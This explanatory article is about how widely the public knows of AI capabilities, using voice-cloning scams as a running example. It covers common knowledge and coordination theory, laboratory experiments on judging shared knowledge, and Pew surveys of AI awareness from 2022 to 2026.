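# Public Awareness of AI Capabilities: How Far It Spreads, How Fast, and Whether It Becomes Common Knowledge

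## What common knowledge is and why it changes behaviour

Public awareness of AI capabilities is what ordinary people, as opposed to researchers and AI companies, know and believe about what AI can do. Three beliefs matter most: that AI can make pictures, voices and videos that pass for real, that chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) have particular abilities, and that AI is dangerous. People can each hold such a belief without knowing how many others share it, or they can hold it openly, each aware that the others do too. Philosophers and game theorists call this second condition common knowledge, and it lets people do things together that the same number of private believers cannot.

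A phone scam shows the difference. A woman picks up and hears her grandson in tears, saying he has been in a car crash and needs bail money within the hour. The voice is a clone that software made from a recording of him. A few seconds of audio from a social media post are enough, according to *AI-powered scams*, a warning to residents from the City of Roseville, California. Americans reported 22,364 AI-related complaints and $893 million in losses to the FBI for 2025, according to the security company Malwarebytes' *Americans lost nearly $900 million to AI-powered scams, FBI says* (2026). That is about $40,000 a complaint. Calls from fake relatives in distress account for a small part of the losses. Money's *The Scam Targeting Grandparents That Cost Victims More Than $5 Million* gives an FBI figure of a little over $5 million for these calls, and some of the callers presumably used no AI.

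Suppose the grandmother is the only one in the family who knows that software can do this. She hangs up, rings her grandson's own number and keeps her money, without anyone else needing to know.

Now suppose everyone in the family has read about voice cloning separately, so each of them knows about it but doesn't know that the others do. The scammers get nothing. But one night the grandson really is in jail, and he calls from a borrowed phone. His grandmother suspects a clone and hangs up. He doesn't know she has heard of voice cloning, so he calls again and pleads harder, which is just what a scammer would do.

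Finally, suppose they talked it over at dinner last month. He expects her to doubt him, she knows this, and he opens with the code word they agreed on. WFTV, a television station in Florida, reported experts' advice that families choose such a word. The advice is good, but it only works if the family agrees on the word together.

### The hierarchy

A group has mutual knowledge of a fact when everyone in it knows the fact. That leaves open what anyone thinks about anyone else. A second-order belief is a belief about what other people believe, such as the grandson's guess about whether his grandmother has heard of cloning. It can be wrong while everybody's beliefs about cloning itself are right. Common knowledge needs the whole ladder:

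1. Everyone knows that software can clone a voice.
2. Everyone knows that everyone knows it.
3. Everyone knows that everyone knows that everyone knows it.
4. And so on, without end.

K(A) means that everyone in the group knows A, which is called mutual knowledge of A. The group has common knowledge of A when K(A), K(K(A)), K(K(K(A))) and so on are all true. In everyday speech, "common knowledge" means nearly the opposite. The psychologist Steven Pinker points out in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* that people who say it is common knowledge that the local police take bribes are talking about an open secret.

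A puzzle that the mathematician J. E. Littlewood published in 1953 shows why the higher levels of shared knowledge matter. *Common Knowledge* (2001), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Peter Vanderschraaf and Giacomo Sillari, sets it at a barbecue with three diners. Cathy and Jennifer have sauce on their faces, Mark is clean, and nobody can see their own face. Everyone can see at least one messy face, so everyone knows that somebody is messy. But Cathy does not know that everyone knows this. She thinks her own face might be clean, and in that case Jennifer would see two clean faces and would not know that anybody was messy.

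The cook now announces that at least one diner is messy and that he will keep ringing a bell until the messy ones have wiped their faces. At the first ring nobody moves. Cathy reasons that if she were clean, Jennifer would have seen two clean faces, realised that she herself was messy and wiped her face. Jennifer did not, so Cathy must be messy too. Jennifer reasons the same way about Cathy, and at the second ring both of them wipe. Every diner already knew that at least one of them was messy, but without the announcement Cathy and Jennifer might never have wiped their faces.

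David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), a book about how groups keep to conventions that nobody explicitly agreed on, such as the meanings of words. Robert Aumann gave a mathematical definition in 1976. Morris Friedell developed a mathematical treatment before either of them, though Lewis and Aumann usually get the credit.

The economist Stephen Morris restates Aumann's definition of common knowledge in *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (1999). Each person's information sorts the possible states of the world into groups. She can tell which group the actual state is in, but not which state within the group it is. Some events consist of whole groups for every person, so everyone knows when one happens. A fact is common knowledge when such an event has happened and the fact is true in every state where the event happens.

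Lewis started from an event that people witness. Everyone knows the event took place, anyone who knows this also knows that everyone else knows it, and anyone can draw the relevant conclusion from it. If people also know that the others reason as they do, every further level of "everyone knows that everyone knows" follows, without anyone having to work through the levels in their head. Pinker thinks people simply have a sense that something is "out there", and laboratory experiments now test how well they can tell when it is.

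Lewis later called his term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because a group can hold something in this way without its being true. A whole profession can wrongly take it as openly settled that no machine will do its work, and the public can take it as settled that chatbots have an ability they lack.

### When nobody is certain

Strict common knowledge may be impossible for any real group. Vanderschraaf and Sillari describe an argument by the philosopher Harvey Lederman, in which Alice and Bob both look at a toy boat whose mast is 300 cm tall. For all Alice can tell, it looks 299 cm tall to Bob. If it did, then for all Bob could tell, it would look 298 cm tall to Alice, and so on. After two hundred steps the chain reaches 100 cm, so they lack common knowledge even that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Daniel Immerman replied in 2021 that people often know of gaps that break the chain. For example,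 they may know that no boats of certain heights exist. The dispute hardly matters for a country of several hundred million people, because some of them will miss any broadcast.

The workable version of common knowledge is common p-belief, which comes from *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989). Pick a probability p, such as 0.9. A claim is common p-belief in a group if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to the statement that everyone does so, and so on. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) shows that if a joint plan is strictly the best choice for each member when the facts are common knowledge, it stays the best choice under common p-belief for some p below 1. How high p must be depends on the stakes.

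Here is a case with numbers. A hundred parents would like their school to stop releasing children on the strength of a phone call, now that a familiar voice proves nothing. The head will change the rule if at least half of them sign a letter. A parent who signs a successful letter gains 2, over and above whatever good the new rule does for everyone. A parent who signs a letter that fails looks like a crank and loses 3. Staying out is worth 0. If q is the chance that enough others sign, then signing is worth

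2q − 3(1 − q) = 5q − 3,

and this is zero or better only when q is at least 3/(2 + 3) = 0.6. The general rule is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. Morris and Shin use the same rule with a gain of 1 and a loss of M, which gives M/(M + 1).

Making a parent completely certain that software can clone voices does not change q, because q is about the other parents. If she suspects she is the only parent who has heard of cloning, q might be 0.1. Signing would then be worth −2.5, so she is right not to sign, as is every other parent who thinks as she does. All hundred parents can therefore be privately certain that software can clone voices, and still nobody signs the letter.

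Evidence that the other parents are convinced may not be enough to make her sign. Suppose she reads a local poll and now thinks there is a 0.7 probability that most of them believe in voice clones. Like her, they will sign only if they expect enough others to sign. If she gives only a 0.8 chance that the convinced parents expect this, then q is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and she still doesn't sign.

Now the head calls everyone into the school hall and plays a recording of her own voice saying things she never said. Every parent sees the rest of the room listening. Each puts a probability of 0.9 on enough of the others having followed the demonstration, and knows that the others are in the same position. The parents no longer have to multiply a string of probabilities, because one event supports every level of belief about what the others believe. If the parents who followed the demonstration sign,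 then q is 0.9 for each of them and signing is worth 1.5, so they are right to sign. Strictly, common p-belief is about everyone in the group, but the letter needs only half the parents, so it can succeed even if some weren't paying attention.

Signing is then a stable outcome, but so is nobody signing, because a parent who expects no one else to sign is right not to sign. Morris and Shin's models also have both outcomes. Common p-belief makes joint action possible but doesn't guarantee it, which is presumably why organisers pass the letter round before people leave the hall.

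Game theorists have a standard story that shows why passing messages might not get the parents to the same result. Two generals on separate hilltops will win if both attack an unprepared enemy and lose badly if one attacks alone. Only the first general can see whether the enemy is ready. If it is not, he sends a messenger, the second general sends back a confirmation, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each messenger has a small chance ε of getting lost. Suppose the first general hears nothing back. Either his message never arrived, with chance ε, or it arrived and the reply got lost, with chance (1 − ε)ε. The probability that his message never arrived is therefore 1/(2 − ε), which is more than half, and with a heavy loss at stake he does not attack. The second general foresees this and waits for another confirmation before attacking, and the first general foresees that. Ariel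 Rubinstein showed that if the messengers are reliable enough, neither general ever attacks, however many messages get through.

Morris and Shin's remedy is to drop the confirmations. If the plan calls for one message and no reply, the first general is 1 − ε sure that the message arrived, and both attack. The generals who exchanged seventeen confirmations had more levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge than those who sent one message, but less common p-belief. A population in which people trade hints about who has heard what is in something like the position of the generals who exchanged many confirmations.

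Coordination is easier when a failed attempt loses less than a successful one gains, because the threshold drops below one half. Morris and Shin cite a guarantee for this case. If two people start from the same prior probabilities, a fact with probability 1 − δ is common p-belief between them with probability at least 1 − δ(1 − p)/(1 − 2p), for any p under one half. With δ at 0.01 and p at 0.4, that comes to 0.97. The guarantee covers the grandmother and grandson, because asking for a code word that the other has forgotten causes only a few awkward seconds. It does not apply to the parents, whose threshold is 0.6.

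### Public events and misjudged majorities

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe uses this logic to explain ceremonies, rallies and television advertising. He focuses on coordination problems, in which each person wants to take part only if others do. People solve these problems with public events, which they witness openly together, so each can infer that the others know too.

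Chwe's examples show the difference between many people receiving a message and many people knowing that others have received it. After Anwar el-Sadat's attempt to raise the price of bread in 1977 led to riots, the Egyptian government gradually made loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Each buyer could notice that a loaf had shrunk but couldn't tell how many others had noticed, as they could have at once with a price rise. In the 1996 Republican primary, Bob Dole's campaign had more than ten thousand Iowans phoned with attacks on a rival's tax plan, and defended the calls as the same message as its television commercials. Chwe replies that people who see a commercial know others are watching, while people who get a call have little idea whether anyone else did.

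Much of what people learn about AI probably reaches them more like those phone calls. A recommendation algorithm can show a clip of a cloned voice to ten million people, each on their own screen. A visible view count makes the clip somewhat more like the commercial, and so does learning that a relative has seen it too.

When people cannot see one another's beliefs, they guess, and the guesses can be badly wrong. Pluralistic ignorance is the state in which most members of a group misjudge what most of the others privately think. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation and 72% believed that a majority of the white people in their area did. Clustering of segregation's supporters in certain areas could explain some of this gap, but if 15% of a population holds a view, at most 30% can live in places where more than half hold it. So at least 42 of the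 72 percentage points were error. Chwe also describes how the idea has been applied to the Soviet Union and eastern Europe, where dissatisfaction was widespread but few people knew how widespread, and the regimes fell after people learned this.

Who talks to whom also matters. Vanderschraaf and Sillari describe Chwe's model of four people who will each join a protest if at least three take part. When the four are arranged in a square, each knows only whether her two neighbours are willing. Each person knows of three willing people, including herself, but nobody joins. Person 1 knows that person 2 is willing, but also that person 2 cannot see person 4. As far as person 1 knows, person 3 might be someone who would never join, in which case person 2 could count only on person 1 and would stay at home. If the links are rearranged so that three of the four all know one another, those three join.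 Acquaintances spread news across a society faster than close friends do, but close friends know what their friends know. News of an AI ability could therefore reach nearly everyone through acquaintances well before it became common knowledge in more than small circles.

Common knowledge does not help with free riding, where each person would rather leave the work to others however many join in. Someone who wants stricter AI laws but wants other people to do the campaigning will not join in because she learns that they agree with her, and she might feel even less need to. Chwe treats free riding and coordination as separate problems, though he adds that people will punish free riders only if others do too.

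### Whose belief an action depends on

What people do with a belief about AI therefore depends partly on whether they can act on it alone.

| Action | Whose beliefs it depends on | Does it follow if belief spreads silently? |
|---|---|---|
| Hanging up on a cloned voice | The person's own | Yes |
| Checking where a video came from before sharing it | The person's own | Yes |
| Using a family code word | The person's and at least one relative's | Only after the relatives talk |
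| A school refusing to trust a voice on the phone | Staff and parents, about one another | Unlikely |
| A political demand for limits on AI | Many voters, about one another, and politicians, about the voters | Unlikely |

If fewer people fall for cloned voices, that is evidence that more people privately believe voices can be cloned, but it isn't evidence either way about common knowledge. A new norm is better evidence of shared belief, but a new law, a nervous insurer or one determined headteacher can also change a rule when hardly anyone's beliefs have changed.

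It helps to separate four levels at which a person can stand towards a given AI ability. Voice cloning will serve as the example.

1. She has heard of it. Pollsters call this awareness, and measure it as the share of people who say they have heard or read about the thing. She may know the words "voice clone" and still picture a robotic monotone.
2. She believes accurately, meaning that her view matches what AI has demonstrably done by that date. The date is part of the test. Someone who decided years ago that synthetic voices are easy to spot may have been right then and be wrong now, and someone who thinks software can read her mind from her voice is wrong in the other direction.
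3. She believes that others believe it. This is a second-order belief, and checking it takes two measurements, one of what people think and one of what people think the others think. A large gap between them, running through most of the group, is pluralistic ignorance.
4. She acts on it. She hangs up, agrees a code word, signs the letter. Records of behaviour are better evidence here than people's accounts of what they would do.

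People do not have to pass through these levels in order. A man who refuses every call from an unknown number acts safely without any accurate belief about AI, and the grandmother who hangs up skipped the third level because she did not need it. Common knowledge lies above the third level. Pollsters can ask people what they think others believe, but people soon lose track when asked what they think others think others believe. Evidence for the higher levels has to come indirectly, from whether people witnessed something together and whether they then changed their behaviour together.

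The awareness lag is the time between the public demonstration of an AI ability and the date when a stated share of adults believe that the ability exists. Despite its name, it belongs to the second level, so people who have only heard of the ability do not count. The share must be stated because the lag can be a few months at 20% of adults and many years at 80%. Polls usually narrow the lag only to an interval. If researchers demonstrate an ability in one March, and pollsters find that 35% of adults believe it exists the following March and 55% the September after that, the lag at 50% is between 12 and 18 months.

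The choice of ability matters as much as the choice of share. "Software can imitate a voice" and "software can imitate a voice from a few seconds of audio" became true at different times, and the public can be up to date on one while years behind on the other. If belief has not yet reached the stated share, the lag is not yet known, but it is at least the time since the ability appeared.

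## How people judge what others know: laboratory experiments

Nobody can hold in their head an endless chain of beliefs about what others believe, yet people manage to meet for lunch, join protests and drive on the same side of the road. At some point they decide that a fact is widely enough known to act on. Pollsters need to know where that point lies to decide how many levels of belief to ask about.

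### Butchers and bakers

In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Kyle Thomas, Pinker and two colleagues presented people with a business decision. They ran four experiments on 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Each participant played a butcher or a baker. The baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns, which would earn more only if the butcher made hot dogs. The butcher faced the matching choice, and hot dogs were worth making only when their price was high.

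The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes the ways in which a baker could learn the price:

- Private knowledge: a messenger told the baker, who had no reason to think the butcher knew.
- Secondary knowledge: the messenger told both of them, and the baker knew this, but the butcher didn't know that the baker had heard.
- Tertiary knowledge: the butcher also knew that the baker would hear, and the baker knew that too, but the butcher didn't know that the baker knew it.
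- Common knowledge: a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

Thomas reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) that about 15% of players tried to work together when they had private knowledge, about 50% when they had secondary or tertiary knowledge, and 85% after the loudspeaker announcement. Pinker gave similar figures of about 10%, just under half and about 90% in a 2016 lecture.

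A baker with secondary knowledge faces a butcher who has heard the price but doesn't know whether the baker has. That butcher has only private knowledge, and only about 15% of players with private knowledge took the risk. If the butchers behaved like those players, a baker who made buns would be matched with hot dogs about one time in seven. Assuming that unmatched buns earn nothing, buns would have to pay nearly seven times as much as dinner rolls to be worth making. About half the players with secondary knowledge made buns anyway, even though they had been told what the butcher didn't know, so many seem to have overestimated the chance that the butcher would take the risk.

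Thomas also said that the private-knowledge figure stayed at about 15% when the researchers changed the payoffs or the number of players. That isn't very surprising, since someone with a 15% chance of finding a partner should stay out at most payoffs. The researchers think people treat common knowledge as a distinct category and don't reach it by adding up levels of knowledge.

Common knowledge seems to affect people's emotions as well as their reasoning. In a later experiment, Thomas, DeScioli and Pinker had participants sing Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" to judges over a video feed. All the singers knew that the judges were watching. Some thought the judges didn't know that the singers could see them, while others thought both sides knew they could see each other. The second group was much more embarrassed.

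### Why a loudspeaker works

In the market game, the loudspeaker could have gotten people to cooperate without anyone thinking about what others were thinking. Corals release their eggs and sperm together by the light of the full moon without thinking about other corals. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) use this example in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*. They wanted to find out whether people who see a public event also conclude that the witnesses know that they all know.

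The researchers recruited 69 people online, excluded nine who failed comprehension checks, and gave the rest three short stories each. In one story, a car crashes in front of a garden that Edward shares with his neighbour Sally. In the public version, Edward and Sally are talking in the garden when it happens. In the asymmetrical version, only Edward is in the garden. Sally's roommate tells her about the crash by phone and mentions that Edward saw it, but Edward doesn't know about the call. In the reciprocal version, the roommate then goes outside and tells Edward about the call.

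Participants rated from 1 to 100 how certain they were that Edward was thinking various things, from "a car crash just happened" to a thought with six layers of one person knowing what the other knows. In the public version, ratings averaged 87.7 for the crash itself and 76.2, 74.1 and 72.5 for thoughts with two, four and six layers. Ratings dropped once the thoughts involved Sally's thoughts as well, but further layers made little difference. In the other versions, the deeper thoughts got much lower ratings.

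The last question used a thought with eighteen layers, which nobody can follow, so the researchers asked participants which of three commentators they agreed with. The first felt that Edward and Sally both know, however many layers someone adds, the second felt that they don't, and the third had no sense of it either way. In the public version, 63.3% of participants sided with the first commentator, compared with 23.3% in the asymmetrical version.

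A second study replaced the stories with cartoons, in case people had trouble with the sentences rather than the situation. The 57 usable participants watched cartoons of two security guards in a library where a student spills coffee. When the guards stood in full view of each other, 89.5% of participants accepted the eighteen-layer thought, compared with 17.5% when each guard saw the spill from behind a bookshelf, unaware of the other.

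De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people combine an ability to follow a few layers of who knows what with a sense of whether an event was public. If it was, they take the deeper layers as given without working through them. An earlier study by James Lee and Pinker found a similar pattern in conversation. When a man in a story invited a woman up to see the view from his balcony, readers grew less sure with each layer of what each character thought the other thought, but they stayed sure at every layer when he asked outright for sex.

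Even when the cartoon guards were hidden from each other, participants put the chance of the deeper beliefs at 30 to 35 out of 100, though the right answer was close to zero. Two of the researchers, De Freitas and Pinker, made the same kind of mistake when they designed the studies. They assumed that the asymmetrical story justified two layers of belief, and Huang had to point out that it didn't.

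The samples of 60 and 57 were small, but a gap of 72 percentage points between the open and hidden guards would not vanish in a larger sample. Individual answers were noisy, and the researchers' model of the ratings, which combined ideal reasoning with a loss of confidence at greater depth, explained only about 30% of the variation among them. Participants judged what Edward was thinking but did not have to act themselves, so the evidence linking such judgements to a person's own choices still comes from games like the one with the hot dogs.

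### The canteen

In the market game the experimenters told players exactly who knew what, and the stories came close to doing so. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) made people work out for themselves who knew what. They define "shared knowledge" as mutual knowledge that may run several levels deep, but only finitely many.

Two colleagues arrive at work between 8:10 and 9:10, always ten minutes apart. Each sees only her own arrival time and chooses to go to the canteen or her office. Both would like to have coffee together, but going to the canteen alone is a very bad outcome, and anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go straight to the office.

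Even a player who arrives at 8:20 cannot safely go for coffee, though it seems obvious that she can. A player who arrives at 8:50 may have a colleague arriving at 9:00, who has to go to the office, and because the penalty for a mismatch is large, she should go there too. A player who arrives at 8:40 may have a colleague arriving at 8:50 who has reasoned this way, so she should also choose the office. The same reasoning applies at 8:30, 8:20 and 8:10. Any rule of the form "canteen if I get in before a certain time" produces a mismatch when the two players arrive on either side of that time. The players can rule out a mismatch only if both go to the office every day.

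The main experiment had 680 online workers, who started with a $10 bonus and lost some of it every round. In each round, players chose the canteen or the office and said how certain they were that their colleague would choose the same, which affected how much they lost. The most confident players lost one cent if both went to the canteen, two cents if both went to the office, and $9.21 if they chose differently. Two such players who always chose the office would have finished ten rounds with $9.80 each. The average player finished with $2.36. More than half lost everything, and only 46 of the 340 pairs got through all ten rounds with money left.

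Another 122 students on AI courses at the Technical University of Denmark played up to thirty rounds for no real money. They did somewhat better but still fell far short of the safe strategy.

A player's arrival time determines how many levels of knowledge she has. At 8:50 she knows that she has time for coffee. At 8:40 she knows that both players do, and each ten minutes earlier adds another level of knowledge about what the other player knows. No arrival time is early enough to make this common knowledge. Choices in the canteen game can therefore be compared with those in the market game.

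| What the player knows | Thomas and colleagues: tried to work together | Bolander and colleagues: went to the canteen |
|---|---|---|
| The fact itself | About 15% | About 50% (arrived 8:50) |
| That the other player knows it too | About 50% | About 90% (arrived 8:40) |
| At least one more level | About 50% | Nearly all (arrived 8:30 or earlier) |
| Common knowledge | About 85% | Cannot arise |

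Players who knew only that their colleague also had time behaved much like people who had heard a loudspeaker announcement. They also did not learn with repetition, and the share choosing the canteen stayed at about 90% at 8:40 and 50% at 8:50 round after round. After a mismatch, online players went to the canteen a little less often, but this only shifted subsequent mismatches to earlier arrival times.

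These choices alone don't prove that anyone was confused. Suppose a player has worked out the whole problem and arrives at 8:20. Her colleague, who arrives at 8:10 or 8:30, will almost certainly go to the canteen. If she follows her proof and goes to the office, she causes the mismatch she was trying to avoid. The all-office strategy is best only if the other player follows it too, so going to the canteen at 8:20 was a good reply to how people actually played.

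Players' answers to questions after the game are better evidence. The researchers asked what time would be safe if the two colleagues could agree on one beforehand. About three quarters named a time between 8:30 and 8:50, and fewer than 4% correctly said that there is no such time. The researchers also asked whether it is common knowledge, for someone who arrives at 8:10, that both arrived before 9:00, and 89% said yes. Bolander and colleagues accept that some of them probably meant the everyday sense of the phrase. The question about a safe time avoids that ambiguity, and people did just as badly on it.

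To rule out the possibility that players just liked the idea of coffee, the researchers gave 12 more students the same problem with numbered cards and marbles. They read the rules aloud to the class and took away all of a player's winnings after a mismatch. The pattern was much the same, though the students were more cautious at the card that corresponds to 8:50. In interviews, most of them still believed that some card was low enough to be safe, and one student asked at the end, "Did you find an optimal number?" Bolander and colleagues call their "curse of shared knowledge" a plausible conjecture, which is about right. The players' stated certainty fell slowly between 8:10 and 8:50, so they did respond to the depth of shared knowledge, but they treated the difference in kind between shared and common knowledge as a small difference in risk.

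### What a survey can ask

A pollster can ask people what they think others believe, for example, "Out of 100 adults, how many do you think believe that software can copy a person's voice?" If people generally act as though a fact is public once they think others know it, the answer provides most of the information needed to predict what they will do.

The parent who had read the local poll doubted that the convinced parents expected enough signatures, and that doubt left her estimate of the letter's chance of success just short of the 0.6 she needed to sign. A parent who thinks like the canteen players has no such doubt and puts the chance at 0.7. Signing is then worth 5 × 0.7 − 3 = 0.5 to her, so she signs. If most parents do the same, the letter goes through, and none of them finds out that the knowledge wasn't common. The canteen players lost money because one person on the wrong side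 of 9:00 was enough to ruin the plan for both, whereas the letter can succeed even if a good number of parents have never heard of voice cloning.

The test is better at showing that a belief isn't public than at showing that it is. If most adults think that few others believe in voice clones, the belief isn't public, however many people hold it privately. A high estimate is weaker evidence, because it could come from an event that everyone watched or from a belief that spread quietly until people began to assume that everybody had it. This difference can affect whether people cooperate. In the market game, players who had been told that their partner didn't know that they knew cooperated only about half the time. A teacher is in a similar position if her colleagues have each told her in confidence that they can't spot AI-written essays. She knows what they think, but she also knows that they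 don't know about one another. So it would help if pollsters asked where people learned something and whether anyone was with them at the time.

They should also expect the answers to be too high. The participants who gave 30 or 35 out of 100 to beliefs that the hidden guards had no grounds for were projecting their own knowledge, and people who know about voice cloning will probably also do this when they guess how many others know. Some second-order belief will therefore appear even for facts that aren't public, which is another reason to compare people's guesses with what they believe themselves.

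None of these experiments was about AI, so how far their results apply to it is partly guesswork. Most of them put people in pairs and showed them the rewards in writing, whereas a voter deciding whether to campaign for limits on AI has millions of potential partners and no table of payoffs. People also disagree about whether AI is dangerous, while nobody in the market game disputed the price of a hot dog. Someone can be sure that her neighbours have heard the warnings without knowing whether they believe them. A survey that asks how many other people have heard of a danger therefore doesn't measure the second-order belief she would act on, which is her estimate of how many of them think the danger is real.

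## How many people have heard of AI: tracking surveys, 2022 to 2026

Awareness, meaning only having heard of something, is the lowest of the four levels, and pollsters have measured it far more often than the others. Most of their polls are one-offs. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, lists the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps. A tracking study puts the same question to comparable samples year after year, so a change in the answers probably reflects a change in the public.

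The best tracking series on awareness is in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026). Pew, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, recruits a panel of adults at random and surveys several thousand of them at a time. It has asked panel members five times how much they have heard or read about AI, beginning in December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Then, 26% said "a lot" and 85% said at least "a little". By February 2026 those shares had risen to 48% and 96%.

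Nearly every American adult has heard of AI, and about nine in ten already had by the summer of 2023. The share who have heard a lot can still grow, so it is a better measure of how fast awareness is spreading.

### How fast awareness rose

Percentage points are a poor unit for speed because a share can't go past 100%. Going from 26% to 33% means reaching about one in ten of the people who are left, while going from 92% to 99% means reaching nearly all of them. The usual remedy is to convert each share p to its log-odds:

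log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds are 0 when p is one half, negative below that and positive above it. In the simplest model of how news spreads, people hear it from those who already know it, and the log-odds rise in a straight line over time. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used the same scale to test whether use of the chatbot Claude was growing.

| Interview dates | Heard "a lot" | At least "a little" | Log-odds of "a lot" | Rise per year since the previous poll |
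|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–18 December 2022 | 26% | 85% | −1.05 | |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 33% | 90% | −0.71 | 0.53 |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 40% | 94% | −0.41 | 0.29 |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 47% | 95% | −0.12 | 0.35 |
| 17–23 February 2026 | 48% | 96% | −0.08 | 0.06 |

The dates matter because the gaps between polls range from under eight months to over a year. From December 2022 to June 2025 (910 days), the log-odds that a randomly chosen adult had heard a lot about AI rose by 0.93, or 0.37 a year, which means the odds grew by about 45% a year.

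A share of 90% has log-odds of 2.20, which is 2.32 above the June 2025 figure. At the earlier pace of 0.37 a year, the share would reach 90% in a little over six years, in late summer 2031. Starting from the February 2026 figure, the same pace would reach 90% in spring 2032. At the pace between the last two polls, it would take about 40 years.

That last number isn't a serious forecast, because it rests on a rise of one percentage point. The margin of error in February 2026 was 1.6 points, and if the June 2025 poll had a similar one, the true change could be anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of about three. At the earlier pace, the share would have reached 53% by February. Even a three-point rise would be only about half that pace, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the slowdown.

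A change in the question might have affected the 2026 result. Until 2025, Pew first explained that AI is designed to learn things humans usually do, such as recognising speech or pictures. In 2026 it dropped the explanation and just asked, "How much have you heard or read about artificial intelligence (AI)?" Someone who hears a definition involving speech recognition may think of her voice assistant and say "a lot", or may decide that the subject is more technical than she thought and say "a little". Pew gave everyone the new version, so nobody can separate its effect from a real change in awareness.

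Pew's poll results also vary for reasons that margins of error don't cover. The share of adults who had heard nothing at all about ChatGPT was 27% in July 2023, 34% in February and March 2024 and 20% a year later. Millions of people don't forget that they have heard of ChatGPT, so much of the seven-point rise must come from how the polls were run. A five-point shortfall in a single poll is therefore decent evidence that growth in awareness slowed, but not proof.

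The line also may never have been heading for 90%. People presumably judge "a lot" against what they think is normal, so as coverage grows, they would need to have heard more about AI to say they had heard a lot.

Awareness of chatbots has grown faster than awareness of AI in general. In August 2024, 72% of adults had heard at least a little about chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and 28% had heard a lot. In February 2026 the figures were 87% and 44%. The log-odds of having heard a lot rose by 0.46 a year, more than twice the 0.21 for AI in general over the same eighteen months. Two polls are too few to show whether this rise has also flattened.

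These figures set a minimum for the awareness lag, since someone who has heard nothing about chatbots can hardly have an accurate view of what they can do. In February 2026, 13% of adults had heard nothing about them, so the lag for awareness to reach 90% of adults was already more than three years for every ability ChatGPT had at its release. The real lag is probably longer, because many of the other 87% will have heard the name and little else.

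### What people have in mind

In 2026 Pew added a question about which type of AI comes to mind first. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report that 29% of adults named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator*, 7% images and videos, and 6% generative AI or the large language models behind chatbots. About 1% named scams, fraud and impersonation. Fewer than one in 200 named AI agents, although agents were already doing a lot of programming work by then. People could give only one answer, so the question doesn't measure how many have heard of agents. But it suggests that people who say they have heard a lot about AI have mostly heard about chatbots.

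What people mean by "AI" may also have changed over time. Pew has asked Americans how often they think they interact with AI. The share who said at least several times a day fell from 28% in December 2022 to 22% in February 2024, then rose to 36% in February 2026. Americans probably didn't encounter less AI in early 2024 than they did before ChatGPT had caught on. They may have stopped counting the software that recommends films and filters spam, and begun to think of AI as something you type questions into.

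Some people are also unsure when they are using AI. In the 2026 survey, 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they didn't, and 10% weren't sure.

About half of American adults (51%) do not use chatbots, though most of these non-users already know that chatbots exist. When Gottfried and colleagues asked them for major reasons, 60% cited a lack of interest, 54% worries about their personal information and 45% distrust of the answers, while 29% said they didn't know how to use chatbots. Only 5% thought it very or extremely likely that they would start within a year. Non-users will keep learning about AI second-hand, from the news, from relatives, or from AI-generated summaries that they may not recognise as AI.

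### Who has heard less

In February 2026, 61% of Americans under 30 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* shows that the gap widened between 2022 and June 2025, as the share rose 29 points among the under-30s and 13 points among the oldest group. From June 2025 to February 2026, the share fell from 62% to 61% among the under-30s but rose from 32% to 36% among the oldest group, so older adults don't explain the slowdown after June 2025.

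The age gap is wider for chatbots. Three in ten people aged 65 and over had heard nothing about them, compared with one in twenty of those under 30. If awareness of voice cloning follows the same pattern, the older people whom scammers call while posing as a grandson are the least likely to have heard of it.

Awareness also rises with education and income. In June 2025, 60% of Americans with postgraduate degrees had heard a lot about AI, compared with 38% of those with a high school education or less. In February 2026, a fifth of lower-income adults had heard nothing about chatbots, compared with 4% of upper-income adults. A teacher or journalist whose friends all have degrees could easily overestimate how much everyone else knows.

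Gottfried and colleagues found that 55% of men and only 41% of women said they had heard a lot about AI, even though they were about equally likely to use chatbots (50% and 47%). Men were more likely to use chatbots daily, which may explain part of the gap, and perhaps they also read more about AI. But men were also more likely to call themselves very or extremely confident with chatbots, so part of the gap may arise because men more readily describe themselves as well informed.

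Awareness of AI varies widely between countries. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, and in the median country 34% of adults had heard a lot about AI, 47% a little and 14% nothing. The share who had heard a lot ranged from 53% in Japan to 12% in Kenya, with 52% in France, 30% in Spain and 14% in India. In India and Kenya, fewer than half had heard even a little. Awareness is generally higher in richer countries, and in every country people who are online almost constantly had heard more. In Poland, 68% of them had heard a lot, compared with 26% of people who go online less.

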